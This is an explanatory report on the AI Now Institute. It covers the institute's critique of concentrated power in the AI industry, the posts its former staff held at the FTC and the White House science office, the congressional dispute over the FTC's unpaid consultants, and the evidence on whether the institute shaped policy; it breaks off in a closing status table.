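# Where AI Now Institute alumni went: the FTC, the White House and Signal

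## What is AI Now, and who went from it to which posts?

The AI Now Institute is a policy research institute in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the power of the companies that build it. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who then worked at Google, founded it at New York University in 2017. Starting in 2021, several current and former staff took posts in the Biden administration, most of them at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. One went first to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Whittaker spent less than a year at the FTC and then became president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service.

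### From a symposium to an institute

AI Now gives 2017 as its founding year, but Whittaker told Congress in 2019 that she and Crawford had founded it in 2016. The 2016 date marks a symposium on the near-term social effects of AI, which the two led and President Obama's White House science office (OSTP) organised. So they had already worked with the White House when they opened the institute itself in November 2017, shortly after the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) came out.

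Crawford said at the launch that people were treating AI in health care, education and criminal justice as a purely technical problem. AI Now would treat it as a social problem first and bring in sociologists, lawyers and historians. The founders still worked in the industry they were studying. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) lists Whittaker's affiliations as AI Now and Google, and Crawford's as AI Now and Microsoft Research. Whittaker helped organise a walkout of more than 20,000 Google employees in 2018 and left the company in July 2019.

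AI Now has operated independently of the university since mid-2022. The institute says it accepts no money from corporate donors, including technology companies, and is funded by foundations, generally through grants not tied to particular projects. That statement covers only current practice and doesn't establish who paid for all of the earlier work. The MacArthur Foundation's *AI Report Recommends Stronger Ethical Safeguards* shows that at least one foundation was already contributing in 2018.

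### What the two government bodies can do

The FTC can investigate companies, bring enforcement cases and make rules. *FTC Authority Over AI* (Jung, 2025) traces the agency's authority over AI to a statute against "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC cannot punish conduct unless it breaks a law Congress has given the agency to enforce, and it has no general power to license AI systems.

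OSTP advises the president on science and technology and works with other agencies on policy. It cannot make binding rules, and a former official told Statecraft, an interview series, that the office "has no formal power" and controls no budget.

The FTC can therefore bring a lawsuit based on an idea it adopts, but OSTP has to rely on the president or another agency to act on its ideas.

### The critique of concentrated power

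AI Now's central concern is that power is concentrated in a few companies, which control the data, computing power and markets AI depends on. Whittaker explained the reasoning to the House science committee in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2019). She wrote that many core techniques, including neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples), had existed for decades. The supply of data and computing power had changed drastically, however, and only a handful of companies had large amounts of both.

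A newcomer could not easily catch up, because the large companies already had customers, infrastructure that became cheaper per unit as it grew, and legal protections around privacy that favoured the private sector. These advantages also reinforce one another, though Whittaker did not spell out how. A company with a popular search engine or online shop records what its users do, trains better systems on those records, sells the systems through channels it already owns, and spends the revenue on more data centres. Whittaker noted that even the US government was contracting with companies like Amazon instead of building its own infrastructure and AI.

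Whittaker argued that the many start-ups of 2019 also depended on the large companies, since most spent a significant part of their budgets renting computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. They also struggled to get data, and many scraped the web, bought records from data brokers or made deals in a single field such as health care. Other businesses licensed ready-made AI from the large companies, often under non-disclosure agreements, so someone rejected by a flawed system might never learn that the business had used AI or which company had supplied it.

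Whittaker pushed the argument further in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, an essay for the magazine *Interactions*. She wrote that the celebrated advances of the previous decade "were not due to fundamental scientific breakthroughs in AI techniques" and came mainly from concentrated data and computing power. She argued that if university researchers need corporate resources to study modern AI, the companies gain influence over what those researchers study and what the public learns about the companies. She compared this to the Cold War, when in her account the US military's dominance of research funding shaped academic work and dissenters suffered for it. The essay appeared in the November–December 2021 issue, as Whittaker was joining the FTC.

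Whittaker's claim about breakthroughs is the most contestable step in her argument. Two years earlier she had allowed for "improvements and innovations", and the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, was new in 2017. But researchers at Google invented the transformer, and training a large one takes the resources Whittaker was describing. Her case for concentration therefore holds even if the science deserves more credit than she gave it. AI Now has continued to make that case, and its *Executive Summary Artificial Power* dates the turn to scale to about 2012.

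Concentration was once less prominent in AI Now's work. In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues named "a highly concentrated AI sector" as one of five causes of the lack of accountability in AI, along with missing regulation and weak governance inside companies. They gave far more space to surveillance, automated decisions in government and bias.

### Why fixing bias was not enough

Much of the technical work on biased AI at that time aimed to meet a mathematical standard of fairness. One standard requires equal error rates. For example, a lender's software should reject creditworthy Black and white applicants at the same rate. Another, calibration, requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone, so that among defendants with similar risk scores, the same proportion of each racial group goes on to reoffend. Whittaker and colleagues pointed to results showing that a system generally cannot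 meet both standards at once. Somebody has to choose between them, and mathematics alone can't determine which one to use.

They also had the more basic objection that making facial recognition work equally well on dark and light skin would not make it fair if the people deploying it still aimed it disproportionately at people of colour and low-income communities. In the report's words, "parity is not justice". By the following year, Crawford and Whittaker were presenting the move from "AI bias" to justice as one of the field's main themes, in a talk that AI Now published as *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019).

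Whittaker gave Congress the example of an algorithm that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used since 2013 to help decide whether to detain immigrants or release them on bond. The agency modified it several times to curb overly punitive decisions by its officers, but this failed. In 2017 the agency changed the algorithm so that it only ever recommended detention. That year it detained more than 43,000 immigrants with no criminal history, over three times as many as the year before. It is unclear how much of the rise the algorithm caused, because the Trump administration was tightening detention policy at the same time. Still, the episode shows how easily whoever controls a system can undo a technical correction. Because a government agency held the power here, the case is better evidence about who gets to use AI than about who owns the data and the computers.

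AI Now was just as doubtful about companies policing themselves. In 2018 IBM, Google, Microsoft and Facebook announced or released software for detecting or reducing bias, and a professional body for engineers announced a certification programme for ethical AI. Whittaker and colleagues feared that such tools would let companies declare the problem solved and avoid costlier changes. They also doubted ethics codes, citing an experiment in which telling engineers to consider their profession's code had no observed effect on their decisions. Another of their examples was Google, which was developing a censored search engine for China when it promised not to build technology that contravened human rights principles.

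The same authors still wanted outside experts to be able to audit important systems and publish what they found, but they objected to treating a good audit result as sufficient. Whittaker repeated this objection in January 2020, when she warned another House committee that companies could use technical audits to justify facial recognition without addressing the underlying questions of power.

### What AI Now proposed instead

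The 2018 report made ten policy recommendations. The first was to give more power to the agencies that already oversee particular fields, such as health or education. Whittaker and colleagues preferred this to a single national AI safety body, which in their view would lack the expertise each field needs. They wanted strict regulation of facial recognition and a right for communities to refuse it. They asked companies that sell AI to governments to waive trade secrecy. They also wanted employee representatives on company boards and protection for whistleblowers. The sixth recommendation asked consumer protection agencies to apply truth-in-advertising laws to AI products, which the FTC can do under its existing statute.

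In her testimony Whittaker put algorithmic impact assessments first. In these, an agency would examine a system's likely effects before committing to it, open that review to the public, and keep monitoring the system once it was in use. AI Now had designed the procedure for government, modelling it partly on environmental reviews, and Whittaker asked Congress to require it of private companies too. She also wanted companies to tell consumers which AI systems, from which vendors, had contributed to decisions about them.

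The *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) made twelve further recommendations. The first, as The Next Web reported, was to ban affect recognition (software that supposedly reads emotions from faces) in important decisions about people's lives. The second was to halt facial recognition in sensitive settings.

These early remedies do not match the diagnosis. None of the ten recommendations from 2018 was for regulators to block a merger or break up a company. Most would make powerful companies easier to inspect and challenge but leave them with the same data and computing power.

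### Who went where

In November 2021 Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced five additions to its Office of Policy Planning, which develops the agency's long-range policy. Three came from AI Now. Whittaker became senior advisor on AI to the chair, and Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West became senior advisors on AI. The other two were Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham, and John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University.

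| Person | Role at AI Now | Later posts and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Meredith Whittaker | Co-founder; faculty director | FTC, senior advisor on AI to the chair, November 2021 to 2022; president of Signal since September 2022; still chief advisor to AI Now |
| Amba Kak | Director of global policy | FTC, senior advisor on AI, 2021 to 2022; now co-executive director of AI Now |
| Sarah Myers West | Research scholar | FTC, senior advisor on AI, 2021 to 2022; now co-executive director of AI Now |
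| Rashida Richardson | Director of policy research, April 2018 to October 2020 | Rutgers Law School, visiting scholar, August 2020 to July 2021; OSTP, senior policy advisor for data and democracy, July 2021 to February 2022; FTC, attorney advisor to the chair, February 2022 to April 2023; Mastercard, senior counsel for AI, from April 2023 |
| Varoon Mathur | Technology and health systems research fellow | FTC, advisor on AI; Department of Veterans Affairs, Presidential Innovation Fellow and senior advisor; dates unconfirmed |
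| Alejandro Calcaño | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The word "alumni" fits some of these people better than others. Kak and Myers West went to the FTC and came back to run the institute. AI Now says its leadership was invited to advise the FTC, which is closer to a loan of senior staff than to departures. Whittaker never fully left, since AI Now still lists her as its chief advisor.

According to her CV, Richardson left AI Now in October 2020, two months after she started at Rutgers and nine months before she joined OSTP. She also held a fellowship at the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, from August 2020 to July 2021. When MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported her White House appointment, it described her as an assistant professor at Northeastern and mentioned AI Now as an earlier job. The AI Now Institute confirms both of her government posts in its biography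 of her.

Mathur's posts are harder to date. An undated AI Now Institute biography places Mathur at the Department of Veterans Affairs and the FTC at the same time. Mathur was a Presidential Innovation Fellow at Veterans Affairs, and the biography lists no White House post, though a later appointment could be missing from it.

Calcaño's place in the table is provisional. Calcaño was not among the five people Khan announced in November 2021, and AI Now's 2018 and 2019 reports do not list Calcaño as an author. That does not rule out a junior or later appointment, since Khan did not announce Mathur then either.

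Other former staff have advised public bodies outside the US government. Raji, a technology fellow at AI Now from October 2019 to October 2020, lists advisory roles with a United Nations expert network on AI and with Canada's AI safety institute.

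## What could they do in government, and why were the appointments criticised?

Whittaker, Kak and Myers West went to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as advisers and had no power to set its policy. In November 2021 the agency announced that they would join Olivier Sylvain, the chair's new senior advisor on technology, in an informal AI Strategy Group. The group would advise on emerging technology and work with the agency's chief technology officer, technologists and policy experts. John Kwoka, the economist who arrived with them, had a separate job helping the agency update how it reviewed mergers.

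Khan said the agency's law enforcement and policy work had to keep up with "new market realities". She later told Congress that the FTC brought in outsiders where it didn't have enough expertise, and gave AI and computing as examples. Kak had recently worked on rules for biometric data, such as face scans, and Myers West had studied technology and labour.

### Richardson's staff posts

Richardson had broader duties at OSTP. She wrote legal analysis and policy proposals on AI, privacy, surveillance and the government's technology purchases. According to her CV, she also helped run consultations inside and outside government, worked on speeches and op-eds, and advised the OSTP director and other senior advisers to the president.

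She then moved to Khan's office as attorney advisor, as Northeastern Law Magazine's *Richardson Moves from White House to FTC* also reported. As Richardson describes the job, she advised Khan on enforcement, regulation and the agency's organisation, and drafted and edited policy statements, reports and speeches. She also developed and carried out the chair's priority projects, including rulemaking, new legal theories, leads for investigations and creating new offices. She was Khan's liaison with other agencies and gave Congress technical help.

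Richardson's CV shows how a staff post differs from a consultant's, though it is a self-description and doesn't show how much of any particular document was Richardson's work. Neither an attorney advisor nor a consultant has a vote on what the Commission does, but an attorney advisor can do the agency's continuing work and carry out the chair's decisions. A consultant advises temporarily or intermittently on questions that a federal official raises.

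### The rules for unpaid consultants

Federal law (5 U.S.C. 3109) lets agencies hire temporary consultants and experts, who may work without pay if they waive it in writing beforehand. Under the regulations, a consultant offers advice drawn from broad knowledge or experience, while an expert has unusual skill in a particular field and does difficult work in it. An expert may lead the specific project the agency hired them for, but neither may manage or supervise staff, make final decisions on substantive policy or otherwise act within the agency's chain of command. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Oversight Republicans Question FTC Over Use of Unpaid Consultants* (2022) adds that they may not do the work of regular employees or fill in during staff shortages.

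In a September 2022 letter to Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, the FTC said that within these limits its unpaid people could write memos, help plan information sessions for staff and summarise technical research for the teams working on cases. They could also directly question engineers at companies the agency was targeting. This gave them some influence over what the agency learned, though they could not decide what it did with the answers.

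Advice is not always easy to distinguish from decision-making. Khan's letter relied on White House budget office guidance that lets an outside contractor recommend a course of action and emphasise some conclusions over others, provided an official can override the result. The contractor goes too far if they are so heavily involved, or their draft is so close to the finished product, that the official effectively has nothing left to decide. Whether a memo counted as advice therefore depended partly on what officials did after reading it, and can't be determined from a job description alone.

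Unpaid consultants also have to follow federal ethics law. Each one filed a confidential financial disclosure before starting, and the FTC's ethics team used it to give individual guidance on conflicts of interest and outside work. They then attended an ethics orientation and annual training. According to the FTC's orientation booklet, the conflict rules apply to unpaid people and temporary experts, and cover former employers and second jobs as well as personal wealth.

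Khan (2022) explained the main restriction in *Questions for the Record*, her written answers to senators. Consultants may not take a substantial part in a particular matter that directly and predictably affects their own finances or those of an outside employer. For example, an adviser employed by a university could not work on a case that would predictably cost the university money.

### Which AI Now advisers were unpaid?

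Khan told Congress about ten unpaid consultants or experts the FTC had taken on between January 2021 and August 2022. One of them, the law professor Andrea Matwyshyn, worked in the Bureau of Consumer Protection, and the other nine were in the Office of Policy Planning. Richardson worked in the chair's office, so she was not one of the ten.

Kak and Myers West were very probably unpaid consultants. Fox News reported that in August 2022 the FTC rewrote their job descriptions to include "supporting Bureau staff on cases and enforcement matters". A few weeks later, the FTC used almost the same words to describe the amended duties of its unpaid consultants. Matching language is weaker evidence than a payroll record, but it would be an odd coincidence if the two women had a different status.

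Whittaker's pay status is unconfirmed, and the evidence is weak in both directions. She joined the same office as Kak and Myers West and was named in the same announcement, which suggests a similar arrangement. But Khan's letter lists only Kwoka and Spencer Waller as unpaid consultants who had served as advisors to the chair, and Whittaker's title also included that phrase.

Fox News also names Mathur and Calcaño among the AI Now staff whom the FTC appointed to advisory roles. The claim that Calcaño had a role at both organisations rests on that one outlet's report. Whether either of them was paid is also unconfirmed.

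### The inspector general's audit

On 1 August 2022, the FTC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, issued *Audit of the FTC’s Unpaid Consultant and Expert Program* (2022), which examined whether the agency hired and oversaw these people in line with federal and agency requirements. The period under review began in October 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts* (2022). Recruitment had started late in the Trump administration, and Khan expanded the practice in 2021.

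The auditors found that the programme lacked a comprehensive system of controls, and that the FTC identified, recruited and selected unpaid people without uniformity or transparency across the agency. They also thought the wording of several job justifications came close to describing a policy function reserved for federal employees.

They recommended that the FTC do three things:

- document each person's scope of work, with guidance on what is allowed and prohibited, and explain it to candidates before they start
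- sign an individual agreement with each person that sets out the role and its restrictions
- write standard procedures for documenting what the agency needs and for recruiting and selecting people

The FTC's management said it would revise the relevant part of its manual and standardise recruitment. It is unclear whether it completed these changes. The FTC Office of Inspector General has marked the first recommendation as closed in one entry of the public recommendations database and open in another.

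Neither finding showed that a consultant had decided policy, broken an ethics law or leaked information. The FTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) describes the agency as "vulnerable to a variety of risks", which is a judgement about what could go wrong. In the same report, the inspector general reported no "significant problems, abuses and deficiencies" for those six months and did not list unpaid consultants among the FTC's top management challenges. The inspector general also questioned no costs in the audit, though that means little for a programme without salaries.

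The auditors were testing how the FTC managed the programme, not investigating what each consultant did, so their findings do not clear everyone involved. It is also harder to establish whether people stayed within their role if an agency has not written down what they may do.

Published counts of the unpaid workers differ because they cover different groups. On 18 August 2022, Lee and seven other Republican senators wrote to Khan about 14 unpaid consultants in the Office of Policy Planning. Khan answered that only nine of the 14 were consultants or experts. Bloomberg's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts* gives a larger figure for the whole agency.

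| Count | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| 9 | Unpaid consultants or experts in the Office of Policy Planning |
| 10 | Unpaid consultants or experts in the whole agency, January 2021 to August 2022: nine in the Office of Policy Planning, plus Matwyshyn |
| 14 | Everyone in an unpaid position in the Office of Policy Planning: the nine, three people on loan from other federal agencies, one Presidential Management Fellow and one person on a temporary assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act |
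| 17 | Workers across the agency whom the FTC did not pay, since October 2020 |

The gap between 14 and 17 presumably reflects people in other offices. AI Now staff made up only part of each group counted. The FTC also took on more unpaid consultants after August 2022.

### Were the duties too open-ended?

Republican lawmakers argued that people meant only to advise had ended up close to making policy. The senators asked why anyone had thought a policy-planning office was suitable for so many unpaid outsiders.

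Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, criticised the appointments in RealClearMarkets' *Beware of Unpaid Consultants In Federal Agencies* (2023), quoting two of the original job descriptions. One consultant was to "act as a visionary leader on economic issues", and another was to advise the chair and senior leaders on legal issues. Neither description fits the AI advisers' titles, but the wording was loose for at least one other job. In its *Justification and Approval of Employment of Expert/Consultant* for Matwyshyn, the FTC promised her "an integral role in the Commission's strategic direction". An official certified on the same form that her duties would not include performing or supervising operating functions.

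Khan replied that the consultants gave advice and opinions, that federal managers oversaw them, and that only the commissioners as a body could set general policy. The amended job descriptions explicitly excluded determining policy, supervising staff and doing continuing work that belonged to regular employees. This is a good answer about what the law allowed but weaker evidence of what happened. The FTC amended the descriptions in August 2022, the month the audit came out, so they can't show how anyone understood the job in 2021.

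Fox News objected to another part of the same revision. The FTC had first hired Kak and Myers West for technical and advisory work, without mentioning enforcement. The new descriptions included supporting staff on cases and offering insights "that could lead to enforcement efforts". The change could suggest that the FTC was belatedly recording work they already did. The agency refused to comment to Fox News, but Khan had told Lee that technical support for case teams was a proper use of consultants. The revision also met part of the auditors' request by spelling out both the work and its limits.

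### Who was paying them?

Lee suggested that "privately funded consultants" would be a better name for people who drew salaries from outside organisations while they worked on FTC policy. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas argued that they could not be objective because their income depended on outside interest groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about consultants whose employers might compete with the companies the FTC was pursuing.

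Khan answered that most of the outside employers were educational institutions or other non-profits, over which the FTC has limited jurisdiction, and that the conflict-of-interest rules covered the rest. Cruz then asked whether she would accept unpaid consultants from the oil and coal industries or defence contractors under another administration. She replied that the same ethics laws and checks would apply to them.

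That reply is consistent, but it leaves much of the objection unanswered. Conflict-of-interest law deals with financial stakes, and a researcher who had argued for years that Amazon and Google were too powerful could have no financial stake in a case against them and still join the agency with firm views about it. Whether an agency should seek out such people is a political question. Cruz's example works because many of those who welcomed AI Now's researchers would presumably have objected to an oil company's economists.

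Steidler also objected on constitutional grounds. He argued that if the FTC needed these people, it should have hired them as full-time employees with money from Congress, since unpaid work lets an agency get around its budget. He linked the programme to a 40 per cent fall between 2020 and 2022 in the number of FTC employees who thought senior leaders kept high standards of honesty and integrity, but his only evidence for the link was the timing. When Cruz asked Khan about an earlier drop in the same survey, she blamed poor communication, slow processes and certain workplace policies.

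### Confidential files and closed recruitment

The senators also asked about safeguards and whether unpaid consultants had seen confidential information, but they did not allege a leak. The concern is understandable because an adviser might return to an organisation that campaigns about the same companies. The FTC confirmed that consultants had seen confidential information where their duties required it. The consultants signed nondisclosure agreements, used agency computers and phones for all FTC work, took annual security training and had to return or destroy FTC material when they left.

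The audit supported the critics on recruitment. The FTC did not advertise the positions. Its staff approached people because of their publicly known expertise, and the commissioners other than Khan had no part in the choice. Khan pointed out that a 1950 reorganisation plan gives the chair the power to appoint most staff, so none of this was improper, but it meant that Republican commissioners had no formal opportunity to object.

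On 15 August 2022, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked the FTC for records identifying all unpaid experts and consultants since President Biden took office. In January 2023 it published what it had received (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023). James Comer and other Republicans on the House Oversight Committee had demanded documents in October 2022, noting that Khan claimed "no legal lines have been crossed". MLex's *Khan defends use of unpaid consultants* reported that she also defended the consultants to Republican congressmen. A U.S. House of Representatives hearing record includes an April 2023 article in which Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, said Khan had "handpicked" the consultants.

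### The shared donors

In 2023 Fox News shifted the criticism from the consultants' contracts to the foundations that funded their employers. AI Now's website listed four donors: George Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation, and two organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar, alone or with his wife, Pam. The Soros, Ford and Omidyar networks had also funded the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group whose former head, Sarah Miller, joined Khan's staff, and the Open Markets Institute, where Khan had been legal policy director. Fox News added that everyone on AI Now's team page at the time had advised the FTC in recent years.

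The American Economic Liberties Project replied that it took no corporate donations and was glad to see the FTC hire professionals who were "not former Amazon and Meta lobbyists". Open Society said its grantees gave a voice to people too often excluded from policymaking. AI Now did not respond.

The overlap in funding is good evidence that Khan recruited from a small circle of like-minded organisations. It is much weaker evidence that donors directed what the advisers did, since a foundation can choose groups that already share its views and have no need to instruct them. Fox News did not report that any donor had instructed an AI Now adviser.

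## How much did their critiques shape US policy?

The advisers from AI Now probably had some influence on how the FTC approached AI, but there is no public evidence that they caused any major policy. The clearest official sign of their influence is a 2023 blog post in which the FTC cites Richardson's research and thanks her and Mathur for reviewing a draft. For the larger policies, the case for their influence rests mostly on timing and on interests that AI Now and the FTC shared. Khan had her own reasons for pursuing those subjects as chair, and the Trump administration has since dropped much of the resulting policy.

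### What would count as evidence?

Four kinds of evidence could connect AI Now's ideas to a government document. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- Timing. An agency may act soon after a group publishes a report, but both may be responding to the same events.
- Shared language. An unusual phrase or definition that turns up in both places is suggestive. Words like "bias" and "surveillance" were too common by 2021 to show much.
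- Citation. A footnote shows that someone at the agency knew the work and found it useful, though officials also cite research to support decisions they have already made.
- Official credit. If an agency thanks someone for contributing, that person almost certainly took part. The thanks may not reveal what they changed.

None of these establishes who made the decision. The AI Now consultants could not set policy, so commissioners or permanent officials had to approve every FTC document below.

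### The 2022 report to Congress

On 16 June 2022 the FTC sent Congress *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, a report on using AI against scams, deepfakes, fake reviews, child sexual exploitation and incitement to violence. Congress had requested the report in the 2021 Appropriations Act, according to Privacy World's *FTC Signals Intention to Begin Rulemaking on Privacy and AI* (2022). That law passed in December 2020, almost a year before Whittaker, Kak and Myers West joined the agency, so they did not choose the topic.

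They could still have affected the conclusions. The FTC warned Congress against relying on AI to solve these problems because the tools can be inaccurate and discriminatory and can encourage companies to collect more personal data. AI Now had been making similar arguments about technical fixes since 2018, but so had many other researchers who studied automated content moderation, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of their influence.

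Fox News reported that the FTC had credited former AI Now advisers in a 2022 report to Congress, but didn't name the report. The obvious candidate is the one discussed in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation* (2022). In those remarks, Khan thanked Michael Atleson as the report's primary author and the FTC's advertising division for the research and interviews. She named nobody from AI Now, although she said she was "thrilled" that the agency had built up its group of AI specialists. Both accounts could be right if the advisers had a smaller role that the FTC acknowledged elsewhere.

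The commissioners voted 4–1 to send the report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Commissioner Says Agency Report on AI for Online Harms* (2022). Noah Phillips, a Republican commissioner, objected that the FTC had not consulted outside experts as Congress asked, whereas Khan described "extensive interviews with stakeholders". If Phillips was right, the agency's own AI advisers may have mattered more than usual, because its staff would have had fewer other specialists to consult. This is speculation, though, and the report did not require anyone to act.

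### Which blog posts did Fox News mean?

Fox News also said that in at least two posts in 2023, the FTC credited AI Now people with helping to craft policy and messaging. It did not identify the posts either. One is probably the FTC's *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, which announced in February 2023 a new Office of Technology that would bring technologists together to work on investigations, court cases and policy.

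A note at the end of the post thanks 21 colleagues, including Richardson and Mathur, for reviewing it. Another note, beside an example about software that evaluates teachers, cites Richardson's 2022 law review article on automated decision systems. The thanks are official credit, but reviewing a blog post is a much smaller contribution than making policy.

Richardson may have done more than the note suggests. Her CV lists the creation of new offices among her projects for Khan. The Office of Technology fits that description, though the CV doesn't name it. Mathur's work on the office, beyond the review, is unconfirmed.

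The second post is harder to identify. A March 2023 post on cloud computing fits the subject, because the market for computing power is central to AI Now's critique. In it the FTC asked whether a shortage of cloud providers left customers with worse contracts, and whether confusing prices and product design made it hard to switch. But none of the eleven staff members the agency thanked for that work came from AI Now. The FTC had its own lawyers and technologists working on the subject where one might most expect the advisers' influence.

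### The rule on commercial surveillance

The FTC's most ambitious step was to start work on a rule on commercial surveillance, meaning the collection, analysis and sale of information about people by businesses. A finished rule would have bound companies across the economy and let the FTC seek fines for violations. In August 2022 the commissioners voted 3–2 to publish an advance notice, the first stage of a long process. The notice contained no draft rule. The FTC used it to ask the public whether to write one and what it might cover, including automated decisions and discrimination.

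The timing is consistent with a contribution from AI Now. Whittaker, Kak and Myers West had arrived nine months earlier, and Richardson had been in the chair's office since February, where her duties included rulemaking. AI Now had long argued that companies gained power by collecting data, and the notice treated data collection as a business model, not just a series of privacy lapses.

However, the FTC listed a possible rule on privacy and algorithmic discrimination in its regulatory agenda in December 2021, only weeks after Khan announced the advisers' appointments. They might have helped write the questions over the following months, but they are unlikely to have persuaded the agency to consider a rule in the first place.

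Fox News wrote that the FTC "began developing regulations" on AI data collection and algorithmic decisions in the same month that it issued its 2023 biometric statement. If Fox News meant this rulemaking, the date was wrong by nine months.

### Did an AI Now report lead to the biometric statement?

In April 2023, AI Now published a report calling for stricter regulation of biometric data, such as face scans and voice recordings. On 18 May, the FTC adopted a policy statement on the same subject. Fox News described the two events together, implying that the report had helped bring about the policy statement.

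The dates contradict that inference. Biometric Update's *US FTC posts 6-point biometrics policy to protect consumers* says the idea of a formal policy "first surfaced last summer", in 2022. *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Biometric Information, Signaling a New Enforcement Priority*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, says the FTC was also building on earlier enforcement cases. AI Now's report could conceivably have affected the final edits, but it can't have prompted a policy that was already under discussion.

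The earlier start makes it more plausible that the advisers contributed from inside the FTC. Kak and Myers West were there in 2022, and Kak had worked on biometric regulation. Richardson had co-written a chapter on face surveillance in schools for *Regulating Biometrics*, a 2020 AI Now collection, and she stayed at the FTC until April 2023, a month before this statement came out. She drafted policy statements for Khan, but her CV doesn't say which ones.

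The document's contents don't establish whether AI Now's critiques shaped it. The FTC listed six practices that could put a company in legal trouble, including collecting biometric data secretly and failing to assess foreseeable harm beforehand. Assessing harm in advance resembles the impact assessments that AI Now had proposed, but the FTC already expected companies to assess risks to the security of personal data, and it didn't need a new theory to apply the same approach to face scans.

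Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya unanimously approved the FTC's *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act*. The last Republican commissioner had resigned in March, leaving only Democrats, so the vote is weak evidence of support across parties. The statement's legal effect was also limited. Steptoe's *FTC Policy Statement on Use of Biometric Information Technology Lays the Groundwork* explains that such statements set out how the FTC interprets the law but do not have the force of law.

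### What the FTC was doing already

The best evidence against giving AI Now too much credit is an FTC case from before Khan or any of the advisers arrived. In January 2021 the agency announced a settlement with Everalbum, which developed the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled people about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, and had kept photos after users deactivated their accounts.

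The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with face recognition models and algorithms it had developed using customers' pictures. A model retains what it learned from photos after they are deleted, so a company that had to delete only the photos could continue to profit from them.

The FTC finalised the settlement in May 2021, a month before Khan became chair and six months before the first AI Now advisers joined. The agency had therefore treated face recognition as an enforcement problem, and adopted one of its toughest remedies for misused data, before any of them arrived. According to the FTC's *Tech-Related Programmatic Advances*, it later required other companies, including Amazon's Alexa business, Ring, Edmodo and WeightWatchers, to delete models or algorithms.

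The November 2021 hires can't explain the Everalbum settlement, which came in January of that year. AI Now might have influenced the case from outside, since it had campaigned on facial recognition for years, but so had civil liberties groups, and there is no known evidence that AI Now in particular had an effect.

Khan's own views are the other main explanation, since she had concluded independently of AI Now that data and infrastructure gave companies power. In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, a 2017 law review article, she argued that a dominant platform could harm competition even while its prices were low, partly by controlling infrastructure that its rivals needed and learning from their data. In 2019 she and the law professor David Pozen criticised the idea that Facebook could be made a trustworthy guardian of users' data while its business depended on gathering as much of it as possible.

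This makes it difficult to measure what the advisers added. Khan chose people who broadly agreed with her, so the FTC's policies would have resembled AI Now's positions even if the advisers had done nothing. They most likely contributed by explaining how AI systems worked, suggesting which practices to examine, and helping staff turn a general worry about platforms into questions about training data and automated decisions. The FTC's description of its consultants' duties fits this, but the memos that might confirm it are not public.

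### The White House Blueprint

The White House science office, OSTP, published the nonbinding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. It sets out five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect people's data. People should know when a system is being used and why it reached a result, and they should be able to reach a human instead of the system.

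Richardson is the only person from AI Now known to have worked at OSTP during this period. She was there when its leaders announced the project in October 2021, and her responsibilities included AI policy and civil rights. But she left in February 2022, eight months before the Blueprint appeared, which left others plenty of time to rewrite any early draft.

Her CV does not mention the Blueprint under her White House job. She updated the CV after moving to Mastercard in April 2023, when the Blueprint was already well known, so she could have claimed a part in it. This is only weak evidence against her involvement, because she describes her government work by type and doesn't name individual FTC documents either. The evidence shows only that she was in a position to contribute to the early work.

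The Blueprint overlaps somewhat with AI Now's proposals. Whittaker had asked Congress to require advance assessments of AI systems and to make companies disclose when AI had affected a decision. The Blueprint recommends testing systems before deployment and giving people notice. Civil rights groups and many academics wanted the same things. The five principles leave out AI Now's more distinctive argument, that a few companies control the resources AI depends on. The Blueprint is closer to the institute's early work on accountability than to its later focus on market power.

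### A disagreement over open models

If AI Now's thinking had taken firm hold at the FTC, it should be visible in the agency's position on open AI models. In July 2024 FTC staff published a post on "open-weights" models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and releasing them lets other people run and adapt the model. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* describes the post as a case for making AI models openly available. The staff saw this as a way to help smaller companies compete.

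David Gray Widder, Myers West and Whittaker had been much more doubtful a year earlier, in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They accepted that openness could make a system easier to inspect, reuse and build on, but argued that it would not spread power widely, because training or running a large model still takes computing power, data and human labour, which the biggest companies can best afford. Those companies also control widely used software for building AI. When outsiders improve an open model, the company that released it can use their work in its own products for free.

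A start-up that can download a model avoids the cost of training one, which helps competition even if the start-up still rents its computers from Amazon. The two positions differ on how much this matters, and the FTC was more optimistic than two of its former advisers. The post shows that their views had not become the FTC's settled position. Both had left the agency well before July 2024, so the post isn't evidence that anyone ignored their advice while they were there.

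### Where the policies stand in late 2026

| Policy | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Report to Congress on AI and online harms, June 2022 | Completed; it created no continuing duties |
| Rule on commercial surveillance, begun August 2022 | Abandoned in practice; never finished |
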